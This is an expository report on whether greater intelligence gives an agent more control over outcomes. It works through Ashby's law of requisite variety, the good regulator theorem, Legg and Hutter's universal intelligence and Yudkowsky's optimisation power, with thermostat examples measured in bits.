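# Does Greater Intelligence Give More Control over Outcomes? Entropy, Information and Optimisation Power

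## The question and the concepts it needs

The theory of agents studies systems that act towards goals, such as people, animals, firms, control devices and computer programs. One of its standing questions is how far greater intelligence lets such a system control what happens. A strong chess player beats a weak one almost every time. It is much less clear whether greater intelligence gives similar control over a war, a market or the weather, partly because "control over outcomes" can mean several things.

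This report examines the claim that a more intelligent agent, given its goals, makes the outcomes it prefers more probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, stated this as a rule for prediction in *Optimization* (2008). The more intelligent he believes an agent to be, the more probability he gives to outcomes it ranks highly. His example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) is a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

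That rule describes what an observer should expect, and observers can misjudge how much an agent's intelligence will matter. There is also a risk of settling the question by definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", in the wording that Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). On this definition, more intelligent agents achieve more of their goals on average over environments, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition leaves open which environments the gain occurs in and how large it is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) ordered games by how much thought can influence the result, from fair roulette (not at all) through blackjack (slightly) to chess and Go. An agent could do very well on average and still gain nothing in games like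 roulette.

### Four senses of control

Suppose that a room without heating or cooling is equally likely on any evening to be at any whole number of degrees from 16 to 23. The owner likes 20 best, then 21, 19, 22, 18, 23, 17 and finally 16. Now suppose the room has a thermostat fixed at 20 degrees, with enough heating and cooling to hold that temperature in any weather.

How good an outcome is depends on where the evening's temperature stands in the owner's ranking, but how narrow the range of outcomes has become does not. The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby distinguished the two in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), writing that a thermostat has to hold the temperature within close limits and that these have to be the desired limits. A thermostat jammed at 16 holds the temperature perfectly steady but gives the owner the worst room available. Without a thermostat,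 the room still reaches 20, the best outcome, one evening in eight, though nothing has narrowed the range.

Ashby's own test for a regulator mostly concerns narrowness. He imagines choosing between two water-baths by exposing each for a day to similar disturbances and then reading the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no clue to the heat or cold that reached it. (A bath that sat all day at the wrong temperature would pass that test too, which is why he needs the other requirement.)

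Now suppose the device has a dial. On an evening when the owner leaves it at 20, the room is indistinguishable from the one without a dial, but the owner could have had any of the eight temperatures instead of only one. A third sense of control is therefore how many different outcomes the agent could bring about. It starts to matter when wants change, such as when a guest arrives who likes 23. The wider range belongs to the owner and the device together. The device alone does what it did before, and its aim comes from outside. Ashby remarks that this is true of all such mechanisms, since somebody wants the incubating room hot and the refrigerating room cold.

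Ashby uses the phrase "complete control" for this third sense. In his example, an opponent picks one of three rows in a table, the player sees the choice and picks a column, and the outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. Every row holds one *a*, one *b* and one *c*, so the player can force whichever letter he likes. In a second, larger table, he can still force *a* on every play, but he can't get *b* if the opponent picks the third row, and *c* doesn't appear at all. A player who wanted only *a* would do equally well with either table.

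The fourth sense is how reliably the agent succeeds over repeated trials. Suppose the thermostat works on nine evenings in ten, each evening independent of the others. The chance of ten good evenings in a row is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Reliability also differs from narrowness. If the owner counts anything from 19 to 21 as a success, a loose thermostat that lets the temperature vary over those three values succeeds every time, while the one jammed at 16 fails every time despite its narrower range.

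### Intelligence, information and resources

*Belief in Intelligence* gives a second example, a drive to the airport in a strange city. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way his friend will turn at any given junction, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He says his confidence rests on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there, and knowing the city. Planning is part of intelligence, while knowing the city is information, meaning what the agent has observed. A brilliant planner who lacks this information may do worse than a dull one who has lived there for years. The prediction also depends on the friend having a car, which Yudkowsky does not list.

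The car is a resource, and resources determine what an agent's actions can change. A reader of *Optimization* wrote that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, they might put together a motor vehicle, but on a desert island they might manage a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes Yudkowsky's notion from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed a test: if the agent's surroundings change and the agent does not, its intelligence stays the same, but its wealth may vanish. The test is not perfectly sharp. The commenter conceded that if someone's normal intelligence depends on a certain food or drug, the drug could be counted as part of either the agent or its surroundings.

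Ashby points out that control can fail because an agent cannot see what it needs to, like a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, or because it cannot act as it needs to, as with a lost arm or a stuck rudder. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. If intelligence included better observations or more available actions, it would give more control by definition. One workable way to avoid this is to count only the skill of finding a good policy as intelligence. We could then test whether intelligence gives more control by giving two agents the same observations and available actions, and checking whether the more intelligent one gets more of what it wants.

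A policy need not use observations. A policy is blind if its actions are statistically independent of the state of the environment, and sighted otherwise. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell blunts both bites and blows, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent closely. The shell works much like a blind policy. An agent can therefore reach good outcomes reliably with hardly any information and very little intelligence, provided the environment or its own build makes those outcomes likely.

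Chess comes close to the fair test, since both players see the whole board and start with matching pieces. These same conditions make chess overly favourable evidence for the claim that greater intelligence gives more control over outcomes. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, raises this objection about Go and Diplomacy. It argues that the designers of these games isolated strategic reasoning, whereas power in the real world comes more from the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate.

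Intelligence is harder to separate from information and resources over longer periods, because an intelligent agent can gather information and earn money. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. Holding information and resources fixed therefore understates what intelligence contributes in the long run, but letting them vary overstates it, because they also depend on inheritance and luck.

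### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

An outcome is the state of the world, or of the part under discussion, after the agent has acted. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, without indicating how much better. *Order-theoretic optimization* gives two conditions for a ranking to be an ordering: any two outcomes can be compared, and if *a* ranks below *b* and *b* below *c*, then *a* ranks below *c*. A commenter under *Optimization* gives the example of a girl who prefers Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky and Micky to Billy. Her preferences break the second condition, so she has no preference ordering over the three boys, and it is hard to say which outcome would count as her getting her way.

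An ordering is enough to tell that a room has improved. It is not enough for choosing between gambles. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a commenter takes five outcomes, ranked A to E from worst to best, and two options: a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. Nothing in the ranking settles which is better. A utility function does, because it puts numbers on the outcomes, and the agent can then compare expected utilities:

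EU = Σ p(x) · u(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, u(x) is its utility, and Σ means a sum over all the outcomes. With utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A to E, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. Changing E's utility can change which gamble is better, even when the ranking of the five outcomes stays the same. If E's utility is 5, the second gamble has the higher expected utility, 3.0 against 2.4, but if it is 3.5, the second gamble has the lower one, 2.1 against 2.4.

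These numbers have no natural zero or unit. They come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function u. The choices are the only evidence for u, and they fit a·u + b equally well, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Every expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius looks like twice ten, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

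This is a problem for measuring control, since the obvious measure would be how much utility the agent gained. Suppose the owner's eight temperatures have utilities from 0 (for 16 degrees) up to 7 (for 20 degrees). With all eight equally likely, expected utility is 3.5, and the thermostat raises it to 7, apparently doubling it. If we add 100 to every utility, the same thermostat raises expected utility from 103.5 to 107, a gain of about 3 per cent. If we instead multiply the original utilities by ten, the gain of 3.5 becomes 35. Only ratios of differences stay the same. On all three scales, the thermostat gains half the distance between the worst temperature and the best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore treats as suspect any measure that changes when someone rescales the utilities or adds a constant.

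A gain is also measured against a baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did not act, or acted by default. These two baselines can differ. For example, a thermostat could be compared with leaving the heating off or with leaving it on all day, and it will look more useful against one than the other.

### Measuring in bits

Shannon's entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

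H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

The unheated room has eight possible temperatures, each with probability 1/8. Since 8 is 2 to the power 3, log₂(1/8) is −3, so each temperature contributes 3/8 of a bit and the entropy is 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions are therefore enough to find the temperature. When the thermostat holds the room at 20, the entropy is 0. A device that left two temperatures equally likely would leave 1 bit.

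Entropy is a natural measure of how narrow the range of outcomes is, but a poor measure of whether those outcomes are the ones someone wants. The thermostat jammed at 16 also reduces the entropy of the room's temperature to 0. If the unheated room had been at 16 every evening, its entropy would already have been 0, so heating it to 20 would give the owner the temperature they want without reducing entropy.

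Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose a crude gauge in the unheated room shows only whether the temperature is among the lower four values or the upper four. Each reading leaves four equally likely temperatures, or 2 bits of entropy, so the gauge supplies 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information. Used this way, mutual information measures what an agent has observed.

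The same formula, applied to the dial and the temperature, measures the range of outcomes the owner can choose. If the owner uses all eight settings equally often, knowing the setting leaves no doubt about the temperature, and the mutual information is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. For the fixed thermostat it is 0. Entropy over the same evenings is misleading here, because the temperature varies over all eight values and so has an entropy of 3 bits, just as it did when the room had no thermostat. Mutual information is also 0 if the owner never touches the dial, although the dial still works. Channel capacity solves this problem by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could give. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* identifies the power of an intelligence with the mutual information between the actions open to an agent now and the states of the world it could observe later.

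The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) · log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Let P be the distribution of the room's temperature with the thermostat at 20, and Q the baseline distribution. One temperature has probability 1 under P and 1/8 under Q, so the divergence from P to Q is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The divergence also equals the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) · log₂ q(x), minus the entropy of P, which here is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite, because seven temperatures that are possible under Q have probability 0 under P.

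Unlike a change in entropy, the KL divergence depends on which outcomes become more likely. Suppose the unheated room was at 16 degrees on nine evenings in ten and at 20 on the tenth. A thermostat fixed at 20 and one jammed at 16 would each remove 0.47 bits of entropy, but the divergence from the baseline would be 3.3 bits for the first and only 0.15 for the second. The divergence doesn't take preferences into account. Against the original baseline of eight equal chances, a device that forces the best temperature and one that forces the worst both give a divergence of 3 bits. A measure that reflects the owner's preferences has to combine the baseline with utilities or a ranking, as Yudkowsky's optimisation power does when it assigns 2 bits to reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes.

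The question of whether intelligence gives control therefore divides into four, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. First, does a more intelligent agent reach better outcomes, by its own ranking, than would have happened anyway? Second, how far can it narrow the range of outcomes, and how much must it observe to do so? Third, does greater intelligence bring more outcomes within reach, or do the agent's resources fix that number in advance? Fourth, when an agent must succeed every time, in changing conditions and perhaps against opponents, how much of the remaining failure can extra intelligence remove?

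## Early definitions: selection in bits, and success across environments

Ashby equated intelligence with a power of selection and measured selection in bits. His approach also led to a limit on how far an agent can narrow the range of outcomes, and to a disputed theorem about whether the agent needs a model of the world to do so. Half a century after Ashby, Legg and Hutter expressed their definition of intelligence as a formula for average success across environments.

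### Selection in bits

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, starts from the point that producing answers is easy. He takes an equation of 13 symbols, each of which could be any of 50 letters and signs. There are about 2 to the power 73 such strings, so about 73 binary digits can encode the equation. Air molecules turn left or right when they collide. Anyone who read those turns as binary digits would find the equation in a cubic centimetre of air over a hundred thousand times a second, along with every false equation of the same length. A scribbling child is much like the air in this respect, but Ashby writes that with some mathematical experience the child becomes less productive and more selective.

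Intelligence tests also reward selecting the right option from many. A child who names a toy, for example, has picked one word out of all the words they know. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* therefore suggests that intellectual power may amount to a "power of appropriate selection".

Picking one item from N equally likely ones is a selection of log₂ N bits, and successive selections add up. Picking a single card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit one still leaves 0.7 bits to go. The count depends on the options available as well as the item chosen. In Ashby's example, he hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows, Brown and Green, and settles on Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection, although both have selected the same plumber.

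A secretary who rang a wrong number would also have made a 15.6-bit selection, so the definition relies on the word "appropriate" to account for the agent's preferences. This is a crude way to represent them, since an answer is either right or wrong. Yudkowsky's later measure, optimisation power, counts bits using a full ranking of outcomes.

### Can a machine select better than its designer?

In 1952, Ashby's *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* addressed the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. According to the editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's papers, he answered that a machine able to use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put in, with the rest coming from the environment.

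The 1956 paper explains this through the stoker who keeps a factory running by shovelling coal. His muscles only move the coal, and the burning coal turns the wheels, so he controls far more power than his muscles supply, while energy is still conserved. A gardener does something similar with selection by choosing one sieve from a few, which then separates the stones from the soil.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* quantifies the gain with the example of a thermostat. A water-bath whose temperature needs correcting up or down 100 times a day requires 36,500 one-bit selections a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets about 36 times as much selection in a year as they put in. The extra bits come from the bath, because the thermostat reads the temperature without involving the owner. Ashby grants that this is really supplementation, which looks like amplification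 only to the device's user.

Ashby had built a machine that worked this way, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes, each with a needle, that acted on one another through feedback. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, the machine changed its own connections, taking each new setting from a table of random numbers. It stopped changing them once the needles were stable. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings without knowing which would work.

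Trial and error of this kind can take far too long. Ashby estimates that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both sides in a chess position where each side has ten men. His estimate is much too high because he lets all ten men move at once. Only one man moves per turn, so ten men with six moves each give 60 possibilities per turn. Four turns give about 13 million, which the machine could test in 13 seconds. But every further turn multiplies the work by 60, so trial and error can still take far too long when the machine looks further ahead.

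Ashby's best answer to it concerns problems that can be solved in parts. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing whole combinations would take up to 100 to the power 1,000 trials. If the searcher can settle each component separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought social and economic problems were partly separable in this way, though he conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately.

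The same power of selection therefore achieves much more in some environments than in others. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a room in which every variable affects every other, so that turning a page might change the lights and start the table moving. Ashby writes that no organism could regulate anything in such a world, however it selected its actions.

### The law of requisite variety

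Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the smallest number of different outcomes a regulator can leave possible, given how many disturbances it faces and how many responses it has. It assumes that different disturbances would always lead to different outcomes if the regulator never varied its response.

The room in the earlier example is equally likely on any evening to be at any whole number of degrees from 16 to 23. It now has a heater that is either off or on, and adds 4 degrees when on.

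| Temperature without heating | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 17 | 17 | 21 |
| 18 | 18 | 22 |
| 19 | 19 | 23 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 21 | 21 | 25 |
| 22 | 22 | 26 |
| 23 | 23 | 27 |

The eight rows are the disturbances and the two right-hand columns are the responses. No temperature occurs twice in the same column, so the assumption holds. If the owner wants 20 degrees every evening, at most two of the eight rows can give it, because 20 appears no more than once in each column. The same limit applies to every other temperature, so the eight rows must give at least 8/2 = 4 different temperatures. Switching the heater on from 16 to 19 and leaving it off from 20 upwards achieves this minimum, with 20, 21, 22 and 23.

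With r disturbances and c responses, the minimum is r/c. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, but this minimum may not be achievable. If the heater added 10 degrees, the two columns would have no temperature in common, and all eight evenings would still end at different temperatures. The law also doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are. A heater that added 1 degree could also reduce the number of outcomes to four, but they would be 17, 19, 21 and 23 degrees.

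The heater can be on or off in each of the eight rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for the 4-degree heater. Only one of them leaves four temperatures, while a rule picked at random leaves seven temperatures on average. Finding the best rule is an 8-bit selection in Ashby's sense, so a more intelligent owner could well end up with a much steadier room. But even the most intelligent owner can't get below four temperatures with this heater. Going lower requires more possible responses. A heater that could add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, for example, could leave only two temperatures.

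Having more responses is no use unless they match the disturbances. Ashby's entropy version of the law makes this explicit. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome:

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, which gives the first inequality. The second inequality is the assumption that, for a fixed response, outcomes vary at least as much as disturbances do. The equality is the definition of mutual information. If the heater came on at random, it would still have 1 bit of variety, but its mutual information with the weather would be 0. The entropy of the room's temperature would rise from 3 to 3.5 bits.

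Under Ashby's assumption, a blind policy cannot reduce the entropy of outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* makes a similar point about selection, that the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible. Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* describes later work, including the Touchette-Lloyd theorem on information and control, as a revival of Ashby's efforts.

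Many real situations break the assumption. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Ashby had a version of the law for environments that absorb some of the variety themselves. If each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. Suppose thick walls turned eight kinds of weather into four indoor temperatures. Then k would be 2, and an on-off heater might bring the variety down to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or two temperatures. The tortoise's shell works this way, since many different attacks all leave the tortoise unharmed. Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety" is too strong for such cases.

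He also overreaches when he applies the law to politics. He concludes that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man. Yet in his own chapter on amplification, he describes twenty men who keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature by maintaining air-conditioners. A dictator has officials who see and act for themselves, so the law's limit applies to the whole organisation rather than to the dictator alone.

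The law is about narrowness, the second sense of control, but Ashby connects it to the third, which he calls complete control. If a regulator lets disturbances through, the owner also cannot keep the temperature they chose.

### The good regulator theorem

If responses have to match disturbances, a successful regulator may need a model of whatever it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, and concluded that a brain must model its environment to be successful and efficient. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that over 1,700 works have cited the paper, and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

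Their theorem concerns a system, a regulator, and an outcome that the two jointly determine. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. An optimal regulator may choose at random among several responses to a given state of the system, but the main step of the proof is that all of those responses must lead to the same outcome.

The heater example shows why. Suppose that on evenings when the unheated room is at 19, the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to leave it at 19 or heat it to 23, and otherwise follows the best rule. The room then ends at 23 with probability 3/16 and at 19 with probability 1/16. Always heating would make these probabilities 1/4 and 0. Making two unequal probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy, so the coin-tossing regulator is not optimal. If several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator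 can always use the same one without changing the entropy. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

Low entropy also doesn't quite match what the owner wants. They like 19 degrees better than 23, so they would rather leave the heater off when the room is at 19. Doing so gives five different temperatures and raises the entropy from 2 bits to 2.25, so Conant and Ashby would have to count it as worse regulation.

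Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, calls the claim that a good regulator must be a model simply false if "model" has its usual meaning of something that reconstructs a system's structure or variables from information about it. The theorem requires only that the regulator's response be a function of the system's state. A heater switch meets this requirement, although its position reveals only whether the unheated room was below 20. The proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so there may be nothing to reconstruct.

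Wentworth first relaxes the assumption of perfect information by considering a regulator that sees only some data about the system and maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Two sets of data that imply the same probabilities for the system's state call for the same response. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities and responded to them alone, though it need not do this internally. Wentworth was unsure whether the result carried over to minimising entropy, because there the best response to one input can depend on the responses to others. For instance, heating the room from 19 to 23 lowers the entropy only because the room also ends at 23 on other evenings. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) drops another assumption, that the system and regulator together determine the outcome without randomness.

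His main repair adds conditions that force the regulator to store a model. For example, a device might receive a weather forecast in the morning, keep some record of it, and receive the owner's preferred temperature only in the evening. If the owner always wanted 20 degrees, the device could just record which heater setting to use. But the owner might want many different temperatures. If two forecasts imply different probabilities for the evening's weather, and at least one possible request calls for different settings after them, the device must record them differently or it will sometimes use a worse setting than it could have. If two forecasts imply the same probabilities, the same settings are best for every request, and a device that stores as little as possible will record them identically. The record therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the evening's weather given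 the forecast.

That is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. It depends on optimal decisions, information that arrives in more than one batch, storage that uses up resources, and later information that can change the task in enough ways.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts with an observer who chooses a set of good states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within those states for ever. This is a strict form of reliability, the fourth sense of control. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent, and the beliefs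 may be trivial. They use this to explain why many artificial creatures can perform tasks with no apparent internal model.

All these results show that successful regulation implies a model, but none of them shows that a better model brings more control. For example, someone with a perfect weather forecast but no heater cannot warm the room.

### Average success over environments

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which they published in 2007, scores an agent's policy π by how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

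Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most of the score. No program can compute K for every environment, so the exact score cannot be calculated in practice.

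The formula partly separates intelligence from resources, because within each environment every agent has the same available actions and the same access to observations. But it doesn't penalise computation, so two policies that choose the same actions score the same even if one takes a second to compute them and the other takes a thousand years.

An agent that scores higher on average can still do worse in a particular environment. Suppose there are only two environments, each a game of ten rounds with two levers. In the first, only the left lever gives a reward, which is always 0.1. In the second, only the right lever gives that reward. Suppose also that the environments' shortest programs are 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. A stubborn agent always pulls left. A learner pulls right first and switches permanently to left if it gets no reward.

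| Agent | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The learner has the higher score, but the stubborn agent, whose policy is blind, does better wherever the left lever pays. In the original environment where left pays, the learner loses only one round. It would lose everything in an environment where left pays but a first pull on the right jams the machine. If that environment took 5 bits to describe and replaced the original one, the learner would still score higher, with 0.125 to the stubborn agent's 0.03.

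The ranking also depends on the weights. If the program for the right-hand environment were 6 bits long instead of 3, the stubborn agent would score higher, with 0.25 against about 0.24. Left and right differ only in name, so only the choice of reference computer could make their programs differ in length. This choice matters less for long programs, because changing the computer alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

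The preference for simple environments also makes learning worthwhile. Suppose the rewarded lever could change from round to round, and all 1,024 possible sequences of left and right had equal weight. Past rounds would then give no information about the next one, and every agent would average exactly 0.5. Legg and Hutter's weights favour sequences with a short description, such as "always left", in which past rounds help predict the next. Their measure therefore depends on the assumption that orderly environments matter most.

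The formula measures the first of the four senses of control, how good the outcomes are for the agent, using rewards in place of utilities. It has no baseline, so it includes rewards that the agent would have received anyway. Narrowness does not count at all, and reliability does not count separately, since an agent that always receives 0.5 scores the same as one that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The range of reachable outcomes matters only indirectly, because different environments reward different things and a versatile agent can do well in more of them.

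## Yudkowsky's optimisation power and the objections to it

Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which he proposed in 2008, replaces Ashby's right and wrong answers with the agent's whole ranking of outcomes. The recipe in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to count the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and convert the fraction into bits:

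OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

P is the baseline probability. It equals the counted fraction when all outcomes are equally likely, as in the unheated room from the earlier examples.

| Temperature reached | Temperatures at least as good | Optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (best) | 1 of 8 | 3 |
| 21 | 2 of 8 | 2 |
| 19 | 3 of 8 | 1.42 |
| 22 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| 18 | 5 of 8 | 0.68 |
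| 23 | 6 of 8 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 |
| 16 (worst) | 8 of 8 | 0 |

The score doesn't depend on how much the owner cares about each difference. Going from the second-best temperature to the best adds a full bit, while going from the worst to the second worst adds only 0.19, even if the owner can hardly tell 20 degrees from 21 and can't bear 16. The score also can't exceed 3 bits in this room. A skilled heating engineer and an unskilled one who both achieve 20 degrees get the same score.

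Even with no thermostat, the room averages 1.09 bits an evening by luck. The chance of getting k bits or more by luck is at most 1 in 2^k. So 2 bits on a single evening are weak evidence that anything is steering the temperature, while the chance of getting 20 bits or more by luck is at most about one in a million.

Measuring optimisation power by counting outcomes can give a very different answer from measuring it by baseline probability. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a robot that tidies a room. There are two outcomes, tidy and untidy, so counting gives the robot 1 bit. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, baseline probability would give it 11 bits.

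### Predicting the result but not the steps

Yudkowsky wanted to capture cases like the drive to the airport, in which he can predict the arrival but none of the turns. People usually predict by starting from the present and working forwards, as astronomers do with planets. *Belief in Intelligence* points out that he predicts the arrival differently. He doesn't even need to know which part of the city the drive starts from.

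Suppose the friend's drive has ten junctions, each with three ways to go. A driver who chose at random would follow one of 59,049 equally likely routes. If only one of them leads to the airport, arriving takes 15.8 bits of optimisation power. If a hundred do in another city, it takes 9.2 bits. The friend may have planned equally well in both cities, but more routes lead to the airport in the second.

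A commenter objected that a pinball's path is just as hard to predict, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Other readers replied that knowing how the ball bounces at each point is enough to predict where it ends up, whereas nobody could predict Kasparov's win without knowing that he wants to win. The friend also adapts to obstacles, taking another street if roadworks close one, whereas a pinball doesn't search for a way round a blocked hole.

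The baseline version of the measure correctly gives the pinball about 0 bits, because the ball would have reached the hole anyway. Counting positions on the table would instead give gravity a high score, because the hole covers few of them.

Another commenter found this unsurprising, because every control system works this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather. Yudkowsky thought the word "intelligence" was too narrow for these cases and spoke of optimisation processes, including natural selection.

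Yudkowsky's rule for prediction is that the more intelligent an agent is, the more confident we should be in outcomes it ranks highly. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the ranking. In a comment on *Optimization*, Hanson remarked that any behaviour might count as optimising some preferences. Yudkowsky answered that describing behaviour in terms of goals is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens.

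Suppose that each evening a caretaker offers the room's owner two of the eight temperatures at random, and an observer sees both the offer and the choice. Recording the choices takes 1 bit an evening. If the owner always chooses the temperature they rank higher, the observer can replace this record with the ranking, which describes the owner's goals. There are 40,320 possible rankings, so stating one takes 15.3 bits, which is less than the record of choices takes from the sixteenth evening on. For a room that is always at 20 degrees, a description in terms of goals is never shorter, because "always 20" takes only 3 bits to state. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, which can be fully described without saying that it wants to.

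A high score isn't always evidence of an agent, either. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any agent at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an agent, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an agent compared with without one. Optimisation power uses only the probability without an agent, and calculates it for all outcomes at least as good as the actual one.

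### The switch and the photon

Yudkowsky also describes optimisation power as a kind of entropy. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved (1) or destroyed (0), when nobody knows which position it is in. Forcing it to 1 removes 1 bit of entropy from the switch. Under the laws of physics, two different states of the world can't merge into one, so that bit must go elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. The total entropy hasn't fallen, but the photon's state doesn't matter to the agent, so the world has improved by 1 bit relative to the agent's preferences.

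Someone who cared as much about there being no photon as about the switch being at 1 would gain nothing. Suppose each is worth one point. Beforehand, there is no photon and the switch is equally likely to be in either position, so they expect 1.5 points. Afterwards, the switch is certain to be at 1, but there is an even chance of a photon, so they still expect 1.5. No other operation could do better, because the two possible starting states have to become two different final states, and only one state is worth both points.

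The second law of thermodynamics restricts improvements that come from removing uncertainty, but not those that just replace a known bad state with a good one. If the same person knew that the switch was at 0, they could in principle flip it to 1 without producing any waste heat, and gain a point. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in concluding that the second law would rule out optimisation altogether for agents who didn't care more about some variables than about others.

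For the same reason, optimisation power and entropy reduction can differ widely. Suppose a room is always at 16 degrees without heating. Heating it to 20 removes no entropy, but has infinite optimisation power because the baseline probability of an outcome at least that good is 0. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to give every outcome a nonzero baseline probability.

### From intelligence to control

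Yudkowsky doesn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. The agent ranks outcomes in a stable way, and an observer knows something about the ranking.
2. Few outcomes rank highly, so chance alone seldom produces one.
3. Some policy open to the agent would make a highly ranked outcome likely.
4. The more intelligent the agent is, the better it is at finding and following such a policy.

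So the more intelligent an agent is, the more confident the observer should be that it will reach outcomes it ranks highly.

Stable rankings are common but not universal. In biology, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. According to *Optimization*, a process that goes round such a cycle isn't optimising anything.

Yudkowsky uses a Toyota Corolla to illustrate how rare good outcomes are. It contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and very few of their possible arrangements are a car, let alone one as good. But whether good outcomes are rare depends on what the agent wants. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mentions someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. Such a person can get what they want without much intelligence, and more intelligence would add little.

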